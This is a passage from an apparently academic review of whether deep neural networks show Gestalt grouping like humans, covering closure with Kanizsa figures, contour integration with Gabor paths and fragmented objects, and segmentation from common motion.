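*Amodal completion*, the filling in of an occluded object, is harder to separate from closure. When a tree hides the middle of an elephant, people take the body to continue behind it, but they don't see a contour on the bark. In *modal completion*, people see a contour that isn't there. Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Finding Closure* that the Kanizsa triangle involves both, because the triangle has illusory edges and the disks seem to continue underneath it. Vision scientists still disagree about whether one mechanism produces both.

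Photographs of partly hidden objects are a poor test of closure. Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours*, give the example of a lion in a cage. VGG-19, a convolutional network, gave "lion" a probability of 0.777 when thin bars crossed the animal. Adding four wider bars cut the probability to 0.002 and dropped "lion" to 75th place. The network evidently didn't make up for the missing parts. But if it had still answered "lion", that wouldn't have shown closure, because it might have recognized the animal from an uncovered piece of mane.

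### Fat and thin rectangles

The main experiment by Baker and colleagues used four disks that produce an illusory rectangle. Turning each disk slightly makes the vertical sides seem to curve outwards (a "fat" rectangle) or inwards (a "thin" one). An observer can tell the two apart from the illusory sides or from the angles of the disks, so a correct answer doesn't show which cue the observer used.

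They took AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and replaced its 1,000 outputs with a single output that classified shapes as fat or thin. They retrained only the weights leading to this output, using 22,000 images in which real curved lines joined the disks. The network misclassified 2.7% of new images of this kind.

To find out which parts of the image affected the decision, they borrowed a method that Gold and colleagues had used on people in 2000. Each test image showed a faint figure covered in random noise, at a contrast where the network was right about 75% of the time. Write $\bar{n}_{s,r}$ for the average noise pattern on trials where the figure was $s$ and the answer was $r$. The *classification image* is then

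$$CI = (\bar{n}_{\text{fat},\text{fat}} + \bar{n}_{\text{thin},\text{fat}}) - (\bar{n}_{\text{thin},\text{thin}} + \bar{n}_{\text{fat},\text{thin}}),$$

or the noise that accompanied "fat" answers minus the noise that accompanied "thin" ones. At pixels that don't affect the answer, it averages out to about zero. Baker and colleagues also correlated the noise at each pixel with the strength of the output over 100,000 trials, which gave a very similar map.

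When real lines joined the disks, noise along the lines and noise around the disks both affected the output. Without the lines, only noise around the disks did. For people, the empty space between the disks affected judgments even without lines, as expected if they judge the shape by its illusory sides.

Both of AlexNet's maps came from the same weights. If its output were a weighted sum of the pixels, the two maps would be identical, because the effect of noise at one pixel wouldn't depend on the rest of the image. So the real lines presumably activated units that then responded to nearby noise, and the disks alone did not activate those units. This difference between the maps is more informative than a failure to find an effect, especially since the training images always had useful lines in the gaps.

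The experiment tested only one network, an old one, so it can't support a claim as broad as the title. The comparison with people is also imperfect because Gold and colleagues showed each image for half a second. People with unlimited time might rely on the disks too, though Baker and colleagues think this unlikely.

### Aligned and disordered corners

Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, argue that the noise method could miss contour completion because it finds influential pixels, and a completed contour might exist only in a network's later activations. They cite recordings from monkeys in which the first visual area of the cortex did not respond to illusory contours but the next one did.

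They therefore compared activations directly, using simpler images without disks. A *complete* image showed a whole triangle. An *aligned* image showed only its three corners, each with two short arms, and a *disordered* image showed the same corners, each turned around its own tip. The arms were between 3 and 29 pixels long and the tips were 116 pixels apart, so between 95% and 50% of each side was missing. The closure measure is

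$$C = s(f(a), f(c)) - s(f(d), f(c)),$$

where $a$, $c$ and $d$ are the aligned, complete and disordered images, $f$ gives the network's activations just before the output layer, and $s$ is cosine similarity. If the aligned corners have a similarity of 0.80 to the complete triangle and the disordered ones 0.65, $C$ is 0.15. Kim and colleagues averaged this over 768 sets of three images. The complete triangle always differed from the fragments in orientation and position, because otherwise the aligned corners would have scored well simply by covering the same pixels. Cosine similarity does less harm here than in the dot experiments, since the aligned and disordered images contain the same parts.

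In Inception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the measure was positive and grew with the length of the arms. Kim and colleagues then changed the training and kept the architecture the same:

- After training on random noise with random labels, the network showed no closure, although it had as many images to learn from (1.2 million).
- After training on photographs with their pixels shuffled, it again showed none.
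- After training on normal photographs with shuffled labels, it showed weaker closure, with an average 18.5 standard errors above zero.
- Before any training, it also showed weaker closure, 19.7 standard errors above zero.

A small convolutional network trained on three classes showed the same pattern. A *fully connected* network, in which each unit in the first layer receives input from every pixel, showed no closure even though it classified the three classes equally well. Kim and colleagues conclude that natural images and a convolutional architecture together are enough to produce closure, without any built-in rule for it.

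The untrained network makes this interpretation less certain. Its weights are random, so its positive measure can't come from knowledge of how contours continue. Kim and colleagues attribute the effect to the helpful structure of convolutional networks, but part of the measure may reflect something simpler than a completed triangle. In *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours*, Pang, Biggs O'May and colleagues (2021) suggest one possibility, which is that the corners open towards the centre in both the aligned and the complete image. Units that each detect a single corner would respond similarly to both images even if nothing linked the corners to one another. Longer arms also make a corner easier to detect, so this explanation predicts the same rise with arm length.

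The two studies reached opposite conclusions mainly because they measured different things, though they also used different networks and figures. Baker and colleagues tested whether the gap between the disks influences a decision. Kim and colleagues tested whether fragments and a whole triangle produce similar activations in a late layer. A network could easily produce similar activations without using the gap in its decisions, and Kim and colleagues expect that theirs would fail the noise test too. Closure in Inception was strongest about a sixth of the way through training and then declined slightly. Kim and colleagues suspect that training for classification discards shape information that the labels don't require, which would fit Baker and colleagues' finding.

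### Removing more of the outline

Two studies from a group at KU Leuven extended these tests to nine convolutional networks. In *Investigating the Gestalt Principle of Closure in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues retrained the last layer of each network to name ten polygons, from triangles to twelve-sided figures. They trained the networks on 320 complete polygons, then tested them on polygons with 10% to 90% of each side removed from the middle. With complete polygons, VGG16 and SqueezeNet were right about 90% of the time, while EfficientNet and MobileNet were right less than half the time. Accuracy dropped sharply in every network once 10% of each side was missing, but it stayed well above the 10% expected from guessing until 20% to 30% was missing, then fell quickly. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks did not show closure.

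The sharp first drop is weaker evidence than it looks. The complete polygons in the test had the same sizes, orientations, positions and colours as those in training, so the high starting accuracy may partly reflect memorised images. If so, any small change to the images could have lowered accuracy, whether or not it opened a gap. The study also had no disordered version and did not test people, who might well need to count the sides to tell an eleven-sided figure from a twelve-sided one.

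The 2025 study is better controlled. Zhang and colleagues repeated Kim's test on the nine networks without retraining them, then again with Kanizsa disks in place of the corners. They also tested for the configural effect that Biscione and Bowers had used for dots. Here, the base images contain two opposite corners of a square, and adding the same two corners to both images completes a square in one but not the other. The table gives the size of the effect under Kim's measure and, for the configural effect, the largest share of each side that could be missing with the effect still positive.

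| Network | Triangle corners, Kim's measure | Triangle disks, Kim's measure | Square corners, configural effect | Square disks, configural effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | moderate or large | small | 20% | 30% |
| EfficientNet B0 | moderate or large | small | 40% | none |
| Inception V3 | moderate or large | none | 30% | none |
| AlexNet | small | none | 40% | 30% |
| ResNet-50 | none | none | 50% | 40% |
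| SqueezeNet V1.1 | moderate or large | small | none | none |
| ShuffleNet V2 | moderate or large | small | 20% | none |
| DenseNet-121 | small | small | 40% | 40% |
| MobileNet V3 | none | small | 40% | 40% |

Only VGG16 and DenseNet-121 showed some positive effect in all four tests, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that these two show closure. Inception, the network on which Kim and colleagues based their case, showed closure with corners but not with disks. In the networks with a clear effect for corners, Kim's measure rose by at least 0.003 for each extra pixel of arm length, or about 0.08 over the full range. With disks, the steepest rise was about a third of that.

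Zhang and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may be better at amodal completion than at modal completion, since only the Kanizsa figures require the modal kind. They also mention the simpler possibility that the disks are large and black, and that training a network to give the whole image one label does not teach it to ignore them.

 

The four networks with the strongest configural effects for square corners, AlexNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet V3, had the weakest results for triangle corners under Kim's measure. If both measures tracked closure, the same networks should tend to score well on both. The choice of layer may partly explain the mismatch, because Zhang and colleagues used the last convolutional layer in some networks and a later, pooled or fully connected layer in others.

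They also report that networks whose activations better match the monkey's primary visual cortex are more likely to show the configural effect. That link depends heavily on SqueezeNet, which has a match score of 0.158, while the other eight networks score between 0.446 and 0.538.

When the gaps were large, adding the extra corners made the images harder to tell apart in every network except VGG16. This means the added corners interfered, which is different from the gradual weakening of closure that people show as gaps widen.

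### Networks with feedback

All the networks so far pass signals forward only. In the brain, later visual areas also send signals back to earlier ones, and there is physiological evidence that this feedback contributes to illusory contours. Pang and colleagues tested the idea with *predictive coding*, in which each layer tries to predict the activations of the layer below and the network uses the errors to correct itself over many steps. At each step, a layer's activations $e_n$ change by

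$$\Delta e_n = \beta\,(u_n - e_n) + \lambda\,(d_n - e_n) - \alpha\, g_n.$$

Here $u_n$ is the input from the layer below, with negative values set to 0, and $d_n$ is the prediction from the layer above. The first two terms move the activations part of the way towards these values. The last term subtracts $g_n$, the gradient of the layer's error in predicting the layer below, which makes that prediction more accurate. The usual settings are $\beta = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, so each activation keeps 70% of its previous value at each step.

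Pang and colleagues trained a small three-layer network with feedback to reconstruct natural images, then to distinguish real squares from sets of four randomly turned disks. They tested it on disks that all faced inwards, an arrangement it had never seen. The probability it gave to "square" rose from essentially zero on the first processing step to 0.478 after 100 steps. For disks that all faced outwards, where people see no square, it was 0.201. Three feedforward networks stayed at or below 0.003 for both arrangements.

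The feedback therefore pushed the network towards "square" even without an illusion, and only the difference between 0.478 and 0.201 is specific to the inward arrangement. The comparison with forward-only networks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every network was trained to classify images with cut disks as "not square". A forward-only network could have grouped the disks and still given that answer.

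The reconstructed images are better evidence, because they show a change in brightness between the inward corners, which detecting the corners can't easily explain. Pang and colleagues compared the brightness just inside and just outside the expected sides of the square, where the original image is uniform. With dark disks, the inside became slightly brighter, as it does for people, and with light disks it became darker. The difference was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for a real square, but it was 5 to 10 times larger than for outward or random disks. It disappeared when they set $\lambda$ to zero or trained a network without feedback from the start.

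Training on natural images mattered here too. A network that Pang and colleagues pretrained only on squares and disks responded the same way to inward-facing and outward-facing disks. They also added feedback to a version of VGG that had not been trained on the test shapes. The brightness effect appeared in that network too, but it faded after some steps, and they had chosen settings that favour the illusion.

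Feedback may not be the only way to get this effect, since Li and colleagues found that networks trained on masked images also produce faint edges between Kanizsa disks. But success with Kanizsa figures does not carry over to every illusory contour. *Abutting gratings* are two sets of parallel lines, shifted so that their ends meet along a path where people see an edge. *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception* (2025) concludes that most current networks essentially cannot perceive that edge.

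### Which side is the figure?

The Kanizsa triangle also involves figure-ground assignment, because people see the triangle as lying in front. One cue for this is convexity. When a curved border separates two regions, people tend to see the region that bulges outwards as the figure. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* reported a similar preference in a masked-image transformer, but based this on a few example images.

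*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested the cues in 25 transformers. For each network, the researchers trained a probe on photographs to predict whether a patch belonged to the figure or the ground from that patch's activations. The best probes were 98% accurate. The main object in a photograph is usually near the middle and has a distinctive texture, so the researchers then tested the same probes on artificial images without these clues.

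Replacing the textures with random ones barely affected many of the probes, but those on most networks trained on ImageNet labels lost substantial accuracy. All the probes did well on random shapes surrounded by background, and most favoured the convex side of a curved border as figure. They showed no clear preference for symmetrical regions, but probes trained directly on the symmetrical images could find those regions, so the activations contain information about symmetry that is only weakly connected to figure and ground.

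This is good evidence that many transformers encode figure and ground, and that the encoding depends on shape. Probes built on untrained networks did much worse, so the architecture alone doesn't explain it. As with the same-object probes, though, the networks may never use this information.

### Editing a preference for convex shapes

Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, went further and changed the network. They worked with BEiT, a transformer trained to predict hidden image patches. It predicts a code for each patch from a fixed list, called a codebook, rather than predicting pixels, so researchers can compare its scores for competing completions.

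They generated 10,000 images of black darts on white. A dart is a four-sided shape like an arrowhead, with a notch in one side. If $S$ is the dart and $\mathcal{H}(S)$ is its convex hull, the smallest shape without notches that contains it, then the notch is

$$M = \mathcal{H}(S) \setminus S.$$

They hid the patches covering $M$. BEiT could fill them with black, completing a convex triangle, or with white, restoring the notch. It reliably completed the triangle.

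To trace this preference, they used the fact that a transformer adds the output of each attention head to a running total, from which it computes the final scores. Each head's direct contribution is therefore a separate term in the sum. For head $h$ in layer $l$, with output $o_{l,h}$ and codebook matrix $W_{\mathcal{V}}$, they calculated

$$A_{l,h} = (o_{l,h}^{\top} W_{\mathcal{V}})[\text{black}] - (o_{l,h}^{\top} W_{\mathcal{V}})[\text{white}].$$

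A positive value favours the triangle and a negative one favours the notch. The running total stayed close to neutral through most of the network and moved clearly towards the triangle only in the last layer. Among the individual heads, head 9 in layer 0, the first layer, made a small but consistent contribution towards the triangle. Later heads contributed in both directions, with head 6 in layer 9, for example, favouring the notch.

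Arnold and Gröbner then multiplied only the output of head 9 by a number $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the network is unchanged, and at $\alpha = 0$ the head has no effect. With $\alpha = 0.3$, BEiT's predictions moved from the triangle to the notch.

An intervention like this is stronger evidence than a correlation because the image and all the weights stay the same. Later layers might have cancelled head 9's small contribution. When reducing that one output changes the completion, the head must be part of the cause, which even an accurate probe can't establish.

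It is less certain that the head carries a preference for *convexity*. The hidden notch has black on two sides, so a network that fills gaps with the colour of nearby patches would often complete the triangle too. If head 9 mainly spreads colour from visible patches to hidden ones, weakening it would leave the notch white, which is also the background colour. Testing white darts on black, or gaps inside solid shapes, would help separate these explanations. Arnold and Gröbner also tried several heads but show the scaling results for only this one, and they acknowledge testing a single architecture on artificial images.

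### Which claims about grouping the studies support

Kim and colleagues' results, and most of those in *Finding Closure*, support *sensitivity*, meaning that the arrangement of the fragments changes the activations. They don't establish that the fragments form *one unit*, because separate corner detectors could produce the same results. The polygon experiment supports none of the four claims because it lacks a disordered comparison. The figure-ground probes come closer to showing a unit because they find a signal shared across an object's patches, but that signal could mark any figure without distinguishing one object from another.

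Two studies support *use*, each within a narrow task. In Pang and colleagues' network, feedback changed both the reconstruction and the decision about squares. In BEiT, one head changed how the network filled a hidden region, but Arnold and Gröbner did not test whether it affects the label of a photograph. Baker and colleagues' result is evidence against both use and a *human-like pattern* in AlexNet. The brightness effect in Pang and colleagues' network is the best evidence for a human-like pattern. It goes in the same direction as in human perception, but they did not compare its size with measurements from people.

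## Good continuation

A Kanizsa figure has only a few parts on a blank page, and the three-dot rows that tested linearity were also free of clutter. Natural scenes are full of edges from other objects, so a visual system has to find the fragments of one contour among them. *Contour integration* is the process that links these fragments by good continuation.

### A hidden path

The standard task comes from a 1993 experiment by David Field, Anthony Hayes and Robert Hess. They showed observers pairs of displays filled with Gabor elements, which are small, soft-edged patches of stripes. In one display, all the elements pointed in random directions. In the other, some of them lay along a winding path and pointed along it. Observers had to say which display contained the path. The elements on the path were no more crowded than the rest, so the only clue was how their positions and orientations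 fitted together.

Hess, May and Dumoulin (2013), in *Contour integration*, review how well people detect a path made of separate elements. People do well when the path is straight or bends moderately from one element to the next, but their accuracy drops abruptly once it bends sharply. Accuracy also depends on how the elements are oriented relative to the path. People find "snakes", whose elements point along the path, most easily. "Ladders", whose elements lie across it, are harder, and "ropes", whose elements all slant at the same angle to it, are almost impossible to detect. An ideal observer would detect all three equally well, so the difference must come from the way people link the elements.

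Field, Hayes and Hess proposed that each element has an *association field*, a surrounding region in which it links to other elements according to their position and orientation. Elements that fit on one smooth curve strengthen each other's signals, especially when they are close together and similar in orientation. Elements that don't fit suppress each other. Good independent evidence supports this idea. Wilson Geisler's group predicted people's accuracy in a contour task from the way edge fragments line up in photographs. In the primary visual cortex, long-range horizontal connections mostly join neurons that prefer similar orientations and whose receptive fields lie in line. A neuron there usually responds more strongly to a bar in its receptive field if a second bar, outside the field, lines up with the first.

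The association field seems to describe only central vision. Reuther, Chakravarthi and Martinovic (2025), in *Contour integration in the parafovea and the near periphery*, had 12 observers look for snakes 7°, 10.5° and 15.75° from the point they were looking at. At 7°, moving the elements apart barely changed the contrast observers needed, especially for fairly straight snakes. At the two larger distances, the contrast they needed rose steeply with spacing. Reuther and colleagues conclude that people have two mechanisms, and that only the central one works like an association field. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so one that matched people in central vision would probably find snakes better than people do in the periphery.

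### Sideways links or successive filters

A single long filter could also detect a straight path, without sideways connections, by adding up the elements along it. But plain addition wouldn't explain why people do almost as well when every second element has its light and dark stripes swapped. Suppose each of four elements contributes +1 or −1 to the filter, depending on which of its stripes are light. Matching elements add up to 4, but alternating ones add up to 0, the same as an empty display. Squaring each contribution before adding gives 4 in both cases.

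Keith May and Hess built a model on this principle in 2008. Small filters respond to the elements, the model squares their responses, and larger filters join the squared responses across the gaps. An earlier model by Hess and Steven Dakin joined responses only within one orientation, so it failed on curved paths. May and Hess let the joining continue across neighbouring orientations, and their model integrated curved paths easily. Hess and colleagues consider both this explanation and the association field consistent with much of the evidence.

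A small filter, a nonlinear step and a larger filter are also the basic components of a convolutional network, so there was already some reason to think that a purely feedforward network could integrate contours.

### Pathfinder and recurrent networks

In *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*, Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018) used a task called Pathfinder to argue for horizontal connections. Each image has two winding dashed paths, several shorter distractors and two circles. The circles mark either both ends of one path or one end of each path, and the network decides whether a path connects them. Because every image contains two paths, the network has to work out where a path leads, not just detect one.

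Their network is *recurrent*, meaning that it feeds its own output back in and processes the same image over several steps. Its main layer, the horizontal gated recurrent unit (hGRU), also has sideways connections between neighbouring units. Write $X$ for the input from an ordinary convolutional layer and $H^{(2)}$ for the state of the hGRU. At step $t$, the layer first calculates how strongly its units inhibit one another and subtracts the result from the input:

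$$C = W * \left(G \odot H^{(2)}[t-1]\right)$$

$$H^{(1)}[t] = \tanh\left(X - C\,(\alpha H^{(2)}[t-1] + \mu)\right)$$

Here $W$ holds the weights between neighbouring units, and $*$ means the network slides them over the image like a filter. $G$ contains numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the previous state gets through, $\odot$ multiplies unit by unit, and $\alpha$ and $\mu$ set the strength of the inhibition. In a second stage, the layer uses the same $W$ to let units excite one another, then mixes the result with the old state. Because $W$ covers 15 by 15 positions, a signal can travel at most seven positions each time the network applies $W$, but much further over several steps.

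A single hGRU layer with eight steps came close to perfect accuracy on paths of 6, 9 and 14 dashes. It needed four steps for the shortest paths, six for the middle ones and eight for the longest, as expected if signals spread along the path. People also need more time when the ends of a curve are further apart.

Small feedforward networks did much worse. Those with one layer in place of the hGRU did no better than chance on the two longer lengths. Of those with five layers, only the version with the largest filters came close on the longest paths. But four large feedforward networks solved the whole task. ResNet-152, a convolutional network with 152 layers, had nearly 1,000 times as many adjustable weights as the hGRU, and the other three, designed to label every pixel, had 200 to 400 times as many.

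The advantage of sideways recurrent connections is therefore efficiency, since feedforward networks can also follow a path if they are big enough. The hGRU is also worth taking seriously as a model of human vision because, after training on contours in photographs, its weights resembled an association field, with excitation between elements in line and inhibition between elements at right angles. The design allowed this pattern but did not impose it.

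### Contour detection without feedback

Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, tested whether an ordinary feedforward network could do the task that Field, Hayes and Hess gave to people. Each display had 256 Gabor elements, and in half of the displays 12 of them formed a path. Each display with a path had a matching one in which the same 12 elements kept their positions but had random orientations. The researchers trained a linear readout on each layer of AlexNet to distinguish displays with a path from those without.

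Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With random weights, no layer of AlexNet reached 60% accuracy. After ordinary training on ImageNet, the best layer reached 68%. Doshi and colleagues then *fine-tuned* the network by training all its weights further on about 5,000 contour displays. The best layer then reached 94.3%.

Doshi and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned network's high accuracy came from a shortcut, such as finding several nearby elements with similar orientations. They shifted the path elements sideways, off the path, by up to 8 pixels. Neighbouring elements stayed close together and similar in orientation but no longer lined up, and accuracy fell almost to chance. This is strong evidence that the network relies on good continuation.

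To find out which part of the design made this possible, they built four versions of AlexNet, called PinholeNets, with much smaller receptive fields. Neighbouring elements on a path were roughly 32 pixels apart, so a receptive field of 11 or 17 pixels could contain at most one whole element. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet before fine-tuning and accuracy on the path task after fine-tuning from the fifth convolutional layer. The AlexNet in the last row had half the usual ImageNet training, which made it about as good at recognising objects as the PinholeNets.

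| Receptive field in the fifth layer | ImageNet accuracy | Path detection |
|---|---|---|
| 11 pixels | 45.6% | 52.3% |
| 17 pixels | 49.3% | 57.0% |
| 31 pixels | 54.5% | 61.8% |
| 33 pixels | 53.9% | 70.7% |
| 195 pixels (AlexNet) | 50.2% | 89.3% |

Large receptive fields are clearly important. Doshi and colleagues claim more specifically that the fields should grow *gradually* from layer to layer. As evidence, they also fine-tuned the networks from a later layer, whose units receive input from the whole image. This helped the PinholeNets with fields of 31 and 33 pixels, but they still fell short of AlexNet, so jumping from small patches straight to the whole image seems to work less well than growing the fields gradually. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the PinholeNets also lack AlexNet's max pooling.

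In the table, a network whose convolutional units have receptive fields only 11 pixels wide can barely detect a path, yet it classifies ImageNet photographs almost as accurately as the half-trained AlexNet. ImageNet training therefore puts little pressure on a network to learn contour integration, even when its architecture would allow it.

### Gentle bends and human errors

To test whether models detect contours as people do, Doshi and colleagues ran an online experiment with 108 people and analysed the data from 78 of them. Each participant saw 200 pairs of displays, one display after the other for half a second each, and chose the one that contained the path. The path turned by 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° or 75° at each element. As in the 1993 experiment, people did worse as the angle increased.

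For each pair of displays, the researchers subtracted the output of the network's "contour present" unit for the display without the path from its output for the display with the path. A larger difference means the contour was easier for the network to detect. Across 1,000 pairs, they correlated this difference with the share of people who answered correctly. The network fine-tuned on a broad mixture of angles matched people poorly, with a correlation of 0.19, partly because it was better than people at finding sharply bent paths.

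They then fine-tuned 16 copies of the network, each on a single angle between 0° and 30°. The copy trained on 20° matched people best, with a correlation of 0.77. The estimated ceiling was 0.786, based on how consistently different groups of people found the same pairs easy or hard. Training on sharp bends made the correlation negative, at −0.49 for 60° and −0.63 for 75°.

None of the copies learned from human answers, but the human data determined which copy counts as the best. A bigger limitation is that the correlation pools all five angles, so some of it must come from both people and the 20° copy doing worse as paths bend more. Correlations within each angle would be a stricter test, because they would show whether the network also predicts which of two equally bent paths people miss. The researchers removed 19 people because their pattern across the angles differed from the group's,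 which could inflate agreement, but the results barely changed when they included everyone.

Doshi and colleagues point out that neighbouring edges in natural images often differ in orientation by about 20°, so human vision may be tuned to the bends people see most often. If so, training on natural photographs should produce the same tuning, but it did not in AlexNet. They suggest that ImageNet may not represent what people see, or that classification puts too little pressure on a network to represent shape.

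The study shows that sideways connections and feedback are not necessary for human-like performance on this task. It can't show that the brain works without them, and Doshi and colleagues don't claim that. They propose that sideways connections strengthen the signals from aligned elements and that later areas combine these signals into a whole contour. Some of the timing evidence that Hess and colleagues review fits a process slower than one forward pass. If the elements keep changing orientation, people can link a straight path at up to about 10 changes per second, but a curved one only at 1 or 2.

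The disagreement with Linsley and colleagues is also smaller than it looks. Detecting a path is easier than working out which of two paths joins two circles, and Doshi and colleagues didn't test AlexNet on Pathfinder.

### Uncrowding

Doshi and colleagues tried the same approach on a second grouping effect. People can easily see whether the lower of two short vertical lines is shifted left or right of the upper one. Drawing a square around the lines makes this much harder, an effect called *crowding*. Adding more squares on either side makes it easier again, which is called *uncrowding*. The usual explanation is that the squares group with one another, so the lines are seen as separate from them. Adrien Doerig and colleagues had argued that the architecture of feedforward networks prevents them from showing uncrowding.

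Doshi and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained VGG19, also a feedforward network, to judge the lines in images where the squares appeared elsewhere, then tested it with the lines inside the squares. When they trained only a readout, accuracy fell to chance as soon as there was one square. When they fine-tuned the whole network, accuracy dropped with one square and rose again with more, as it does in people.

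Of eight training runs, seven learned the task, and only about two of those clearly showed uncrowding. AlexNet could not learn to judge the lines inside the squares even when the researchers trained it on exactly those images. The runs that showed uncrowding refute the claim that a feedforward architecture can't produce it. But most of the successful runs solved the training task without uncrowding, so learning the task evidently doesn't require this kind of grouping.

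### Objects reduced to fragments

Finding a hidden path does not require recognising an object. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, instead used everyday objects, such as a cup, a banana or a pair of binoculars. They replaced each object's outline with separate fragments and varied the number of fragments from 12% to 100% of the maximum that would fit without overlapping. Fifty people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose its category from 12 options. Half saw short line segments that followed the outline, and the other half saw round dots instead.

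The researchers also tested 1,038 networks. For 621 of them, they could translate the network's ImageNet labels directly into the 12 categories. They also trained a new readout for every network, using 120 fragmented images at each level of fragmentation. Human accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the percentage of fragments $x$, and the fitted line is

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.29 \ln x - 0.51.$$

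Each doubling of the fragments therefore added about 20 percentage points. For networks it added about 3 points with their own labels and 6 with a new readout. The fitted lines give these approximate accuracies, where guessing would score 8.3%:

| Fragments shown | People | Networks, own labels | Networks, new readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

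Most networks did about as well as people on complete outlines and the original photographs, so fragmentation was the main difficulty. However, the new readouts show that many networks keep some useful information about fragmented objects that is missing from their usual labels.

A few models came close to people. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that takes both images and text, was nearly as accurate as people without extra training. Among the other networks, the best had been trained on billions of images. Averaged over all conditions, including the complete outlines and photographs, people were right 59% of the time and the best network with a new readout 55%. Across all the networks, training set size correlated with accuracy at 0.81 and mattered more than architecture. But part of this correlation arises because networks with very little training recognise very little. Lonnqvist and colleagues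 had trained about half of the networks themselves, some on only about 500 images.

### Segments and dots

Both people and, on average, the networks were more accurate with segments than with dots. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference *integration bias* and treat it as a measure of contour integration. It tended to be larger in networks trained on more images (correlation 0.59). They conclude that networks can learn contour integration from enough data, without having it built into the architecture.

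The difference is a less direct measure than it appears because, unlike a dot, a segment shows which way the outline runs at one point. An observer could use this information to tell a banana from a lamp without linking any two segments. The hidden-path task avoids the problem because the partner display contains the same elements in different orientations. A similar control here would keep each segment in place but turn it away from the outline. Integration bias also depends partly on accuracy, because a network that guesses on both kinds of image will have a bias of about zero.

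Lonnqvist and colleagues also report that, across 50 networks, those with a larger integration bias performed better on corrupted photographs, with a correlation of 0.67. But integration bias correlated just as strongly with accuracy on normal photographs, so better networks may do better on all three measures. Corruptions such as noise and blur are also a different test from adversarial perturbations.

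They then trained several copies of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on ImageNet together with fragmented versions of the same photographs. These copies acquired an integration bias and a strong *shape bias*, the tendency to classify by outline rather than texture when the two conflict. The shape bias was stronger than in a network that other researchers had trained specifically for shape by replacing the textures in its training photographs. Training on complete outlines had almost no effect, so the fragments must have mattered. Training on fragments slightly reduced accuracy on full-colour objects.

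Lonnqvist and colleagues take this as evidence that contour integration leads to shape bias. However, training on dots alone also raised shape bias above that of the shape-trained network, and dots have no orientation for an association field to use. Training a network to recognise objects from sparse marks along their outlines may be enough to raise shape bias, whatever the marks look like.

### What ordinary training provides

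Doshi and colleagues found little contour integration in networks with only ordinary training. Besides AlexNet, they tested two newer networks without fine-tuning. The best layer of ResNet-50 detected paths with about 69% accuracy, and a vision transformer reached only 58%, even though its self-attention can link distant patches. However, they read out only the transformer's summary of the whole image, so its individual patches may hold more information. ResNet-18 likewise had no integration bias after training on ImageNet alone. In all these convolutional networks, strong contour integration appeared only after training on contours or fragments.

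The results for models trained on billions of images suggest that this isn't true at every scale. GPT-4o is the best example because it needed no new readout, but we can't tell from its score whether it links the fragments or recognises objects from them in some other way. Giving the largest models the hidden-path task, including the version with the elements shifted off the path, would test this. If they did well without fine-tuning, more data would be the likely explanation. If they failed, their success with fragmented objects would probably depend on something other than good continuation.

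## Common fate and coplanarity

A single flat picture is enough to test good continuation. Common fate needs at least two frames, and coplanarity needs an estimate of depth. An ordinary classifier takes one image at a time, so the evidence on common fate comes almost entirely from networks built for video. (Biscione and Bowers included PredNet, a network trained to predict video frames, in their dot tests, but the dots did not move.)

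### Objects visible only in motion

A random-dot display removes every cue to an object except its motion, so any single frame looks like noise. Dots inside the object's outline move with the object, and the others move with the background. Dots often last only a few frames before reappearing elsewhere, so an observer cannot follow any one dot for long.

In 1973 Gunnar Johansson showed that people can recognise a moving body from the motion of a few dots. Motion may also be one of the first cues people use. *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (2025) cites evidence that infants of three to four months divide scenes into objects almost entirely by motion, but also some evidence that they use proximity. A classifier trained on photographs receives no motion cues.

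### Optical flow and motion energy

Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge (2024), in *Object segmentation from common fate*, compared two ways of calculating motion. An *optical-flow* network computes features for two frames separately, matches them, and outputs a direction and speed for every pixel. A *motion-energy* model stacks the frames into a block, with time as the third dimension. A steadily moving dot then traces a slanted line through the block, and a filter with the same slant responds to it. With only one spatial dimension and no smoothing, the response at position $x$ to speed $v$ is

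$$E_v(x) = \Big(\sum_t I(x + vt,\, t)\Big)^2,$$

where $I$ is brightness. If a dot of brightness 1 moves one pixel to the right per frame for three frames, the filter for that speed gives 3² = 9. The filters for a still dot and for a dot moving left both give 1. The filter doesn't need to recognise what is moving. Tangemann and colleagues used a 1998 model by Eero Simoncelli and David Heeger, which was fitted to recordings from MT, a motion area of the primate visual cortex.

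They froze each motion estimator and trained the same small segmentation network on top of it, using 901 rendered videos of an object moving in front of a moving background. They then tested it on 100 new videos and on random-dot versions with the same motion. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the area covered by either, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Motion estimator | Original videos | Random dots |
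|---|---|---|
| Motion energy | 0.759 | 0.600 |
| GMFlow (best of 40 flow models on dots) | 0.885 | 0.381 |
| FlowFormer++ (best on original videos) | 0.908 | 0.092 |

The number of frames doesn't explain the difference between the motion-energy model, which uses nine, and the flow networks, which use two. When the researchers gave flow networks nine frames as well, the gap on random dots widened.

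Twelve people also watched one-second dot videos and chose which of two shapes had moved across the screen. They did better than every flow-based model, but the motion-energy model did about as well as the best participants. The comparison slightly favours the model, because people had to remember the shape until the options appeared, and some reported pressing the wrong key.

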